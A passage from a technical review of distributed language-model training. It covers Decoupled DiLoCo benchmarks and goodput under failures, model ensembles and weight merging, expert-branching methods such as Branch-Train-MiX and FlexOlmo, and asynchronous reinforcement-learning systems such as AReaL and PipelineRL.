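|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
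| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The team concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches the single run at every size. The text results support this, but Decoupled DiLoCo's vision average is lower at every size, and at 5 billion parameters the eight learners did worse on all seven vision benchmarks. Longer training may close the gap. With 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model did better with eight learners than in a single run, scoring 64.9 versus 64.5 on text and 52.1 versus 50.6 on vision.

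A mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token scored 68.4 on text both in a single run and with eight learners under the heaviest failures in that test. Its vision average fell from 54.9 to 54.3, mostly because its score on one image-caption test dropped from 89.0 to 84.9. Without failures, the eight learners scored 67.9 on text and 55.1 on vision. Mixture-of-experts models might have been harder to train this way because their training includes an extra penalty that pushes the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and each learner can balance only its own tokens, not those of the whole cluster.

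The team also gave three of the 5-billion-parameter models the same further training, to check that no weakness appeared later. On school mathematics, the single-run model solved 23.8% of the problems, while the Decoupled DiLoCo models solved 35.4% when trained without failures and 28.7% when trained with them. The two Decoupled DiLoCo models differed by almost seven points, so their lead over the single-run model may be partly luck. On a demanding knowledge test, both scored about three points lower than the single-run model (18.6 and 18.3 compared with 21.4). Their similar scores make this deficit less likely to be luck, but three models are too few to confirm it.

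### Mixed and borrowed chips

A cluster rarely gets all its new chips at once, and a synchronous run on a mixture of old and new chips can go only as fast as the slowest. The team tested Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners on two generations of TPU. Four learners used TPU v5p. The paper's text lists the other four as v5e, but its results table and the method's public announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), list v6e.

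The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. In this experiment, waiting for all eight learners reduced goodput by 16%, while waiting for only one seriously damaged the model. Without a grace window, the synchroniser usually received results from one learner at a time and merged much more often, so each update drew on very little of the cluster's work. The grace window restored the model's quality while goodput stayed at 100%. The model averaged 55.3 on text and 37.0 on vision, compared with 55.1 and 38.2 for a single run on the same amount of text, so the mixture of speeds did little or no damage on these tests.

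Learners can also join for part of a run, for example at night, when other users leave chips idle. The team started with four learners and added between one and twelve more for half of the total compute. If the extra chips increase the cluster by a fraction x and cause no delay, the run should take

0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + x)

of the original time. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens and compared Decoupled DiLoCo with an elastic single run that borrowed the same chips.

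| Extra chips | Time without any overhead | Decoupled DiLoCo | Single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 300% | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Decoupled DiLoCo got the full benefit of the borrowed chips, while the single run became slower unless its cluster more than doubled. The single run had to pause when chips joined and then exchange gradients over connections not reserved for it. Decoupled DiLoCo's loss rose by 0.23% in the largest case, so the extra speed reduced quality very little.

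When the team kept the number of steps fixed instead, the borrowed chips processed additional text. With 300% more chips for half of the steps, Decoupled DiLoCo used 2.5 times the compute but lowered its loss by only 1.3%. The single run's loss fell by a similar 1.4%, which suggests that the batch had become too large for the extra compute to help much. That single run scored only 52.3 on the text benchmarks, while runs with fewer borrowed chips scored nearly 61. The paper doesn't explain how a model with a lower loss could do so much worse, which is another reason not to rely on one run's benchmark average.

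Borrowed chips may belong to a service that customers are using. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a small scale, with a 135-million-parameter model on eight GPUs that shared a server with a language model answering requests. Each merge disturbed the service for about eight seconds. Scheduling merges according to current load worked no better than scheduling the same number at random. Adding a short-term forecast of incoming requests cut the share of answers that missed their time limit from 6.54% to 5.09%. The timing of merges had little effect on training loss in short runs, so a developer could move merges to quiet moments.

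### Eight learners in four regions

The Decoupled DiLoCo team also tested the method over real long-distance connections, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. According to Douillard, the connections between them carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Steps took about as long as they did with all eight learners in one data centre, because exchanging each fragment took no longer than computing a step.

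Douillard puts the speed at more than 20 times that of conventional synchronous training over the same distances. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the team used only the basic network capacity between the sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* concedes that a large project would reserve enough capacity in advance. The paper reports the speed of the 12-billion-parameter run but not the model's quality, so the largest model with published benchmark scores has 9 billion parameters.

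But reserving enough bandwidth for synchronous training would be expensive. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, one-second steps and eight data centres, the synchronous run needed 198 gigabits per second to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 if it sent its changes as 4-bit numbers. In a separate training test, rounding to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, so there is little room to save more bandwidth this way.

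### When the extra goodput pays

A failure stops only the learner in which it happens. A learner with an eighth of the chips also fails an eighth as often as the whole cluster, which leads to a rule of thumb:

goodput of M learners on n chips ≈ goodput of one run on n/M chips

The Decoupled DiLoCo team's simulations follow it closely. Eight learners on 1.2 million chips and a single elastic run on 150,000 both reach 88% goodput. The table gives the goodput for clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. The break-even penalty is the eight learners' goodput divided by the single elastic run's.

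| Simulated chips | 150,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run that stops at every failure | 72% | 57% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic single run | 88% | 80% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| 2 learners | 94% | 88% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 96% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% | 86% |
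| Break-even penalty for 8 learners | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 2.0 |
| Chips that fail as often at Llama 3's rate | 870,000 | 1.7 million | 3.5 million | 7 million | 14 million |

The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. A chart in Douillard's announcement compares 88% with 27%, a ratio of more than 3, because its baseline is the single run that stops at every failure. Eight learners gain a factor of about 1.5 over the elastic run, which Google already knows how to operate.

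The assumed failure rate matters just as much. Llama 3's GPUs failed about once per 5.8 GPU-years, so 1.2 million equally reliable GPUs would fail about as often as 207,000 simulated chips. Interpolating between the first two columns gives a goodput of about 85% for the elastic run and 97% for eight learners, which lowers the break-even penalty from 1.52 to about 1.15. The experiments by Charles and colleagues imply a penalty of 1.23 for eight replicas, or 1.33 against a single run that also uses an outer step. Epoch AI gives a single figure of 1.5. All of these estimates exceed the break-even penalty, so the elastic run would do better.

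Existing clusters are smaller than that. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. At Llama 3's failure rate, these 550,000 chips would fail as often as 95,000 simulated ones. If losses shrink in proportion to failures for clusters smaller than any in the table, eight learners on Colossus 2 would break even only with a penalty below about 1.07, so failures alone would not justify dividing it into eight. For Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt cluster of about 3.7 million GPUs, the break-even penalty is just under 1.4, and eight learners could do slightly better than one.

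Fewer learners may be a better choice than eight. The losses that Charles and colleagues measured for their 2.4-billion-parameter model imply penalties of about 1.05 for two replicas, 1.14 for four and 1.33 for eight, all relative to the single run with an outer step. Dividing goodput by these penalties gives the effective share of the cluster:

| Simulated chips | Elastic single run | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
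|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 89% | 85% | 74% |
| 600,000 | 69% | 76% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 67% | 72% | 66% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 51% | 64% | 60% |

Four learners do better than eight in every row. Going from four to eight on 1.2 million chips raises goodput from 82% to 88%, so it helps only if the penalty grows by less than about 7%. These penalties come from ordinary DiLoCo, which averages whole models every 30 steps. Decoupled DiLoCo's better averaging may have lowered them, and if eight learners had no penalty, they would clearly be the best of the four options on the larger clusters. In the team's own tests, quality held up with two, four and eight learners but slipped a little with 16. For the 2-billion-parameter model without failures, the vision average was 37.6 with eight learners and 33.6 with 16.

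Recovery time could change all of these results. The simulation assumes that an elastic run reorganises within tens of seconds, but Llama 3's run, which was not elastic, lost up to 17 minutes per interruption. If failures are a sixth as frequent but each takes six times as long to repair, a single run loses about as much time as before. A developer whose single run recovers slowly therefore has more to gain from independent learners than one would expect from Llama 3's failure rate alone. Speeding up recovery would bring much of the same benefit without any compute penalty.

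## Models trained separately and combined at the end

When models exchange nothing during training, no run has to wait for another. But each model is trained with only its own share of the compute, and any benefit from the rest has to come from combining the models afterwards. A developer can average their predictions, average their weights, or build parts of them into a larger network.

### What splitting the budget costs

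In a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a language model with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens, D, grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chinchilla's value of 0.34 for a and reports a data exponent, b, of 0.23 to 0.24 from its own experiments. Those experiments used far less text than a normal training run, so the following figures, which take b as 0.24, are rough.

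Under the 6ND rule, a developer can divide one run's budget among eight models in several ways.

| What each of the eight models gets | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| An eighth of the parameters, all the text | × 2.0 | unchanged |
| All the parameters, an eighth of the text | unchanged | × 1.6 |
| Parameters and text both divided by 2.8 | × 1.4 | × 1.3 |

If the single run had the best balance of size and text for its budget, the first option would raise the sum of the two terms by about 43%, the second by about 38%, and the last by about 34%.

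Charles and colleagues trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters in a single synchronous run and reached a loss of 2.326. At the same 20 tokens per parameter, an eighth of that compute would train a model with about 850 million parameters, and interpolating between their other runs gives a loss of about 2.56. Eight DiLoCo replicas that shared the full budget and periodically exchanged updates reached 2.351, closing about nine tenths of the gap between one small model trained alone and the single run. Models trained separately exchange nothing during training, so they can close that gap only by being combined afterward.

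### Why averaged predictions are better

To combine an ensemble's predictions for each token, Kim and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities, which amounts to taking their geometric mean, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The loss is then

ensemble loss = average loss of the members + log Z

where Z is the sum of the geometric means over all possible tokens, before rescaling. Z equals 1 if the members agree exactly and is smaller if they don't, so log Z is never positive. An ensemble is therefore never worse than its members are on average, and it improves on them more when they disagree more.

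Suppose two models both give the correct word a probability of 50%. The first gives 40% to one wrong word and 10% to another, and the second swaps those two probabilities. The geometric means are 50%, 20% and 20%, which add up to 90%. Rescaling them to total 100% raises the correct word to 56%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.59. If both models had put 40% on the same wrong word, averaging would have changed nothing.

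An ensemble reduces errors caused by chance, such as those from the random starting weights or the order of the training text. It can't remove errors that all its members make because the models are too small. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of models. Two models therefore give about half of the possible improvement over a single model, and eight give about seven eighths, but eight also need eight times as much computation for every answer.

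### Early evidence from images

Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, compared one wide network with an ensemble of sixteen thinner ones that had the same total number of parameters. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, the wide network classified 80.6% of images correctly and the ensemble 82.52%. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) also reports an advantage for ensembles at several parameter budgets, although training and running a few separate networks took moderately longer than training and running one wide network.

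Models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of compute, so *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles with single networks by FLOP. The ensembles were more accurate than carefully tuned single networks and needed fewer FLOP to run, and this advantage grew with network size.

*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found that single networks did better when little compute was available, and ensembles did better when there was more. As an explanation, it suggests that small networks fail mainly because they are small, while the errors of large networks vary more by chance. For large networks, training an ensemble often took much less compute than training an equally accurate single network.

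Kondratyuk and colleagues note that ensembles help most when a network approaches the largest size its dataset can support. Language models have rarely come near that limit, because developers could usually find more text.

### When text is scarcer than compute

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the compute spent on pretraining quadruples. To imitate a future with plenty of compute and too little text, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times.

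With ordinary settings, this soon stopped working. More repetition or a larger model eventually raised the loss on new text, because the models were memorising the old text. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight towards zero during training, fixed this. The best value for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily with model size and followed

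L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions. However large the model, this curve never goes below 3.43. Ensembles have lower limits.

| Method, with 200 million tokens of text | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary weight decay | 3.75 (best run) |
| One ever-larger model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 (limit) |
| Ever more 300-million-parameter models, each tuned to do well alone | 3.34 (limit) |
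| The same, tuned to do well together | 3.27 (limit) |
| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 (limit) |

Combining three of the 300-million-parameter models was enough to get below 3.43. Kim and colleagues never got below that with 150-million-parameter models, however many they combined, because those models' shared errors were too large.

The settings that suit an ensemble produce worse individual models. Kim and colleagues doubled the number of passes over the text and halved the weight decay, so each model memorised more. One such model had a loss of 3.71 on its own, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The ensemble still improved because its members differed more.

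Isolation during training seems to matter too. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly on the error of their averaged prediction, and the result was only 0.02 better than a single model. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li to explain this. If several features of the data are each enough for a good prediction, a single training process tends to learn only one, while independent models happen to learn different ones.

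The limits in the table don't account for compute, but the fitted curves allow a rough comparison at equal compute. The best single models with 300 million parameters were trained for 16 passes over the text, and those with 600 million for eight, so both sizes took the same compute to train.

| Training compute | 300-million-parameter models | One larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | One: 3.57 | 600 million parameters: 3.51 |
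| 2× | Two: 3.46 | 1.2 billion parameters: 3.47 |
| 4× | Four: 3.40 | 2.4 billion parameters: 3.45 |

The larger model performs better at the smallest budget, the two are about even at twice that budget, and the ensemble performs better at four times the smallest budget. Each ensemble has half as many total parameters as the larger model, so it takes less compute to run. The last single-model figure is extrapolated because Kim and colleagues trained no model with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

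Even the smallest compute budget in this table is about 480 times what Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter would assign to 200 million tokens. At the growth rates above, a developer already training on all the available text in the Chinchilla proportion would reach the same imbalance between compute and data in between four and five years.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the limit of 3.17. They found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that these continue at larger scales, but Apertus used about 9,000 times as much text as that. The 5.17 estimate also depends on curves fitted to the limits of other curves, which they advise readers to take "with a grain of salt". The largest ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, is firmer evidence. It matched what the ordinary method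 would achieve with 3.75 times as much text, compared with 2.09 times for the best single model.

### Turning an ensemble into one model

Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate existing ones, can avoid the need to run every member of an ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight models with 300 million parameters each generate text, mixed nine parts of it with one part real text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The best ordinary model had a loss of 3.57, the ensemble 3.32 and the new model 3.36, so the new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But it processed 33 billion tokens in training, about ten times as many as the ordinary model, in addition to the compute used for the ensemble.

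When a single model generated the text instead of an ensemble, the new model reached a loss of 3.43, achieving two thirds of the improvement that eight teachers brought. The real text was essential. In a separate test without it, the new model's loss was 4.07, much worse than its teacher's 3.71. A developer short of text could therefore use extra compute for successive runs of one model and get much of the benefit of training separate models.

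### When weights can be averaged

Averaging the weights of several models gives one model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. The result is often called a model soup, after a 2022 paper by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues on fine-tuned image models.

Kim and colleagues averaged two of their separately trained 300-million-parameter language models. The combined model answered 35% of questions correctly on three tests, close to guessing, while a single model scored 58%. But averaging worked well when the copies started from a finished model. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, with four passes each. The table gives the average score on three mathematics tests.

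| Copies | Averaged predictions | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| 8 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

One copy trained on 73 billion tokens of the same collection scored 39.2. Four copies scored higher with slightly less compute, processing 64 billion tokens in total, and with far less text. This comparison somewhat overstates their advantage, because the 73-billion-token run used a larger batch. On 4 billion tokens, reducing the batch size alone added almost four points.

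Averaging the weights of separately pretrained models fails partly because the same network can have its neurons arranged in many different orders. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output. Two models may learn the same features in different positions, and averaging then blends unrelated neurons. Averaging can work when the models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, because the average is the midpoint of that line.

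Averaging separately trained models can fail even when they start from identical weights. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) started eight models from the same random weights and trained each on a different kind of text. The averaged model had a perplexity in the thousands. Averaging could work when the models first shared part of their training, and it worked best when the shared phase took 60 to 70% of the compute. DiLoCo avoids the problem by returning every replica to the same weights after each round.

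### Experts on different kinds of text

Li and colleagues made their models differ on purpose. For half the budget, they trained one model on eight kinds of text, including web pages and American court opinions. They then made eight copies and trained each on a different kind of text, using an eighth of the GPUs. To predict new text, they ran all eight models and gave more weight to those that had predicted the preceding text well.

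The table gives the perplexity of models with 1.3 billion parameters each after the same number of updates.

| Arrangement | Eight familiar kinds of text | Eight new kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 14.2 | 18.4 |
| Eight experts, averaged predictions | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Eight experts without a shared phase, averaged predictions | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Eight copies on random shares of the text, averaged predictions | 17.4 | 20.4 |
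| Eight experts, equal average of weights | 18.0 | 19.5 |

The experts beat the single model, but copies trained on random shares of the text did much worse. In the second half of training, each of those copies read only an eighth of the text, and averaging didn't make up for the text each one missed. The ensembles that Kim and colleagues built did well, but every member read all the text. Members that have to divide the text apparently need to do so by subject.

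The equal average of the experts' weights also did worse than the single model. It is the only entry besides the first that produces one general model. Li and colleagues got a much better 13.4 on the familiar text by giving the relevant experts more weight in the average, but this requires a different merged model for each kind of text and a sample of that text to decide how much each expert should count.

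Separate training was also faster. With 1.3 billion parameters, the experts completed 33% more updates per second than the single model because they exchanged less data. This speedup is smaller than the increase in compute for each prediction, which needs eight experts.

Li and colleagues reduced that overhead in a larger experiment with 64 experts of 350 million parameters each. New experts started from weighted averages of existing ones, so they needed less training. The 64 experts took 2,565 GPU-hours to train and together had a perplexity similar to that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model that took 6,144. Using only the eight most relevant experts for each text made almost no difference to quality, though eight experts still have more than twice as many parameters as the single model.

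### Building the experts into one network

A collection of separate experts is awkward to train further, for example to follow instructions. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues solved this in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) by joining the experts into one mixture-of-experts model. They trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 separately, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia.

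Sukhbaatar and colleagues then combined these three models and the original into one network. In each layer, the four models' feedforward blocks, which process each token on its own, became alternative experts. They averaged the remaining weights, including attention, and added a router that sends each token to two experts. They then trained the whole network on 80 billion tokens of mixed text.

The best comparison is with a mixture-of-experts model that started as four identical copies of Llama 2's feedforward blocks and was trained jointly throughout. It used 1,007 GPU-days and averaged 47.3 on a set of tests. The model made from separate experts used 926 GPU-days and averaged 47.9. It was trained on 533 billion tokens instead of 252 billion, because training the experts separately took much less compute per token. Its lead comes almost entirely from code, where it scored 34.0 against 30.7,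 and it was slightly behind in mathematics.

Further tests suggest that the final joint phase mainly trains the parts to work together. Freezing the experts during this phase hardly changed the average score. But even models trained from the same starting model can have internal parts that no longer fit together. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut up the feedforward blocks and built each new expert from pieces of all four, the average on a smaller set of tests dropped from 34.7 to 22.2.

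*DiPaCo* (2024), from Google DeepMind, falls between separate training and periodic synchronisation. It builds the model from modules, and each group of chips trains one path through them. Several paths share each module, and DiLoCo synchronises the copies of a shared module. According to an automatically generated summary on Hugging Face's page for the paper, DiPaCo outperformed an ordinary model with a billion parameters, but the summary gives no figures for compute.

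The joint phase in Branch-Train-MiX requires access to every contributor's text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed that requirement so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then builds a small mixture-of-experts model with two copies of the public model's feedforward blocks. The owner freezes one copy and all the attention weights, and trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private text.

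Because every new expert is trained alongside the same frozen expert, the new experts work reasonably well together. Each owner also trains one row of the router, a list of numbers used to identify which tokens suit that owner's expert. Joining the models then means stacking the experts and the rows. Shi and colleagues include an optional final step of tuning the router on public text that resembles the private text.

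They compared the methods using public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The table gives average scores over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Equal average of weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint mixture-of-experts, same compute, half the text | 46.3 |
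| Joint mixture-of-experts, twice the compute, all the text | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored 1.5 points higher than joint training at equal compute, but 3.7 points lower than a joint model trained on the same text, which took twice the compute. The test used only 100 questions per subtask, so the lead is less certain than the deficit. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting FlexOlmo model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2, an ordinary model that continued from the same point with equal training compute, but it needed 2.5 times as much compute for each answer.

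Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo both start with a large single run. For Branch-Train-MiX, Sukhbaatar and colleagues copied Llama 2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, and trained the experts separately on another 453 billion, about 18% of the total. In the second FlexOlmo experiment, separate training accounted for under 4% of the total. These methods are therefore alternatives to the last part of a single run, where a developer adds specialised skills to a model that already works.

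Li and colleagues came closest to replacing the whole run when they trained eight experts from random weights without a shared phase. On new kinds of text, the experts reached a perplexity of 17.8, compared with 18.4 for the single model. With this small improvement, each prediction took about eight times as much compute, and averaging the weights was not a workable way to reduce it without a shared phase.

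## Many agents gathering experience for one model

Reinforcement learning can use thousands of chips to train a single model. The actors only gather experience, and the trainer uses it to update one set of weights, so the developer has no separate models to average or merge at the end.

Reinforcement learning divides more easily across machines than pretraining because most of the work is producing training data. In pretraining, the text already exists, and the chips spend nearly all their time computing gradients that the replicas then have to combine. In reinforcement learning, each recorded attempt, or rollout, is independent of the others, so the actors producing them never need to communicate with one another. A slow actor delivers fewer rollouts, and a crash loses only the attempts in progress.

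Actors also send back very little data. INTELLECT-2, a model that volunteers helped to train over the internet, learned from 4,096 rollouts at a time, each at most about 32,000 tokens long. At four bytes per token, the text of all these rollouts is at most about 0.5 gigabytes, compared with 62 gigabytes for the model's weights. Every actor needs a copy of the weights but doesn't send one back, so no all-reduce is needed.

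### One cycle of training

1. The trainer sends its current weights to the actors.
2. Each actor attempts tasks, usually several times each. For a language model, an attempt is a piece of text, which may include calls to tools such as a search engine.
3. A program scores each attempt, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on a piece of code. Success often earns 1 and failure 0.
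4. The system discards rollouts that would teach the model nothing or that come from weights that are too old.
5. The trainer computes gradients from the remaining rollouts and updates the weights.

A common way to turn scores into gradients is to compare attempts at the same task. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the average score is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has one of −0.25. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

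If all 16 attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Hard tasks therefore need many rollouts. When a model solves a problem only 1% of the time, about 15% of groups contain a success, so the actors must generate nearly seven groups on average for each one the trainer can use.

### From video games to language models

Researchers developed this division of labour for agents that play games. A3C, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016, ran several workers that each played their own copy of a game. Each worker computed gradients and applied them to shared weights without waiting for the others, so A3C had the same problem with stale gradients as asynchronous pretraining.

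In IMPALA (2018), the actors sent experience instead of gradients to a central learner, which computed the gradients and updated the weights. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) describes this separation as a way to keep GPUs busy. IMPALA's actors kept the same weights for a whole episode, such as one game. SEED RL, a successor from 2019, allowed the weights to change during an episode.

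By the time experience arrives, the learner has usually changed its weights. The experience then reflects the old policy, meaning the probabilities with which the earlier weights chose each action. IMPALA corrects for this by giving each action a weight:

importance weight = min(c, new policy / old policy)

The fraction divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new policy would choose it with probability 0.6, the action gets three times the weight. If the old probability was 0.01, the fraction is 60, and one rare action could dominate the update. The cap c prevents this but biases the result somewhat towards the old policy's behaviour. Piché and colleagues set c to 5 for a language model.

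Unequal weights make experience less informative. Researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size, which for N samples with weights w is

(sum of w)² / (N × sum of w²)

Fresh samples all have the same weight, so their score is 1. If nine of ten samples have a weight of 0.5 and the tenth has a weight of 5, the score is 0.33, so the ten samples are about as useful as three fresh ones.

OpenAI Five reached superhuman performance in the team game Dota 2 in 2019. It combined asynchronous actors with PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI Five as evidence that stale experience harms learning in games. OpenAI Five's actors all gathered experience for one learner, whereas DeepMind's AlphaStar trained a league of agents with separate weights.

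### Why generating text takes so many chips

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what training on it takes. Yet Fu and colleagues assigned three quarters of their GPUs to generation, and Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) assigned 44 of 60 servers to it in *INTELLECT-3*.

The main reason to run many rollouts at once on a GPU is that a language model writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each one. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies about 14 gigabytes, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.014 milliseconds at the chip's peak rated speed. Reading the weights once is enough to add a token to every rollout in progress, so the GPU can use the waiting time to extend other rollouts. By this calculation,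 it needs about 300 simultaneous rollouts to keep its arithmetic units busy. Piché and colleagues measured a similar threshold on an H100, where throughput rose until the GPU was handling 256 rollouts.

If the number of rollouts stays the same, adding GPUs helps less than one might expect, because each GPU gets fewer rollouts and spends more of its time reading weights.

Rollouts also vary greatly in length. In a synchronous system, all the GPUs generate a batch, wait for the longest rollout to finish, train on the batch, and start again. In an example from a conference presentation of *AReaL*, most rollouts in a batch take ten minutes, but one takes two hours. A GPU that finishes after ten minutes is idle for 92% of the generation phase.

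Developers can generate enough rollouts for several updates at once, which gives each GPU more to do. But the later updates then train the model on rollouts from an older version of itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, Piché and colleagues could generate enough for 32 updates at once before training became unstable, and it diverged at 64.

### Letting generation and training overlap

AReaL runs generation and training on separate GPUs, so neither has to wait for the other. Whenever the trainer finishes an update, the actors pause mid-rollout, load the new weights and continue generating. A long rollout may therefore contain text from several versions of the model.

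A controller limits how far the actors can run ahead. It accepts a new rollout only if

⌊(total rollouts − 1) / batch size⌋ ≤ updates so far + maximum staleness

where the brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 512, ten completed updates and a maximum staleness of 4, the system may generate up to 7,680 rollouts in total. The trainer has already used 5,120, so up to 2,560, or five batches, can be in progress or waiting. With a maximum of 0, only the current batch can be in progress, and the system becomes synchronous.

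Fu and colleagues compared AReaL with its own synchronous mode and with verl, a widely used synchronous system. The table gives training times in hours on equal numbers of GPUs.

| Model | verl | AReaL, synchronous | AReaL, asynchronous | Speed-up over verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| 7 billion | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| 14 billion | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.0 |
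| 32 billion | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

The headline speed-up of 2.77 comes from the first row and is measured against AReaL's slower synchronous mode. No asynchronous model scored more than one point below a synchronous one on the main test for its task, though each result comes from a single run. The speed-up was smallest for the largest model, so the biggest models may benefit less.

PipelineRL works similarly. Its actors check for new weights between tokens, receive them over a fast network and continue generating text. They keep the stored calculations for the text so far, which came from older weights, whereas AReaL's actors recompute them. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old calculations changed the model's behaviour only slightly.

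They express learning speed as a product of two quantities:

improvement per hour = improvement per rollout × rollouts per hour

A simulation with 128 GPUs shows how overlap raises the second quantity. When the GPUs alternate between the two jobs, they generate at a rate of 18.3 tokens per unit of time and train at 26.0. Each token has to go through both phases, so the overall rate is

1 / (1/18.3 + 1/26.0) = 10.7

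When the jobs run side by side, 44 GPUs generate at a rate of 16.9 and the other 84 train at 17.1. The overall rate is 16.9, which is 57% higher than when the jobs alternate. The 44 GPUs generate almost as fast as all 128 did when the jobs alternated, because each GPU now always has a full load of rollouts, whereas then the load shrank as the shorter rollouts finished.

In an experiment on 128 H100s, PipelineRL reached the same scores about twice as fast as the conventional method. The factor of two is less certain than a direct measurement, because Piché and colleagues estimated the conventional method's speed by running a modified PipelineRL on fewer GPUs and correcting for the difference. PipelineRL's improvement per rollout was indistinguishable from that of conventional training with 8 or 16 updates per batch of rollouts, so it was faster because it processed more rollouts in the same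 time.

### How stale can experience be?

PPO normally limits each update to keep the new policy close to the one that generated the rollouts. This holds the model back if that policy is several versions behind. Fu and colleagues changed the objective so that the importance weight still uses the old policy, but the limit is measured from the weights just before the update.

They tested the change on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and on MATH 500, an easier set.

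| Maximum staleness, in training steps | AIME, standard PPO | AIME, corrected | MATH 500, standard PPO | MATH 500, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

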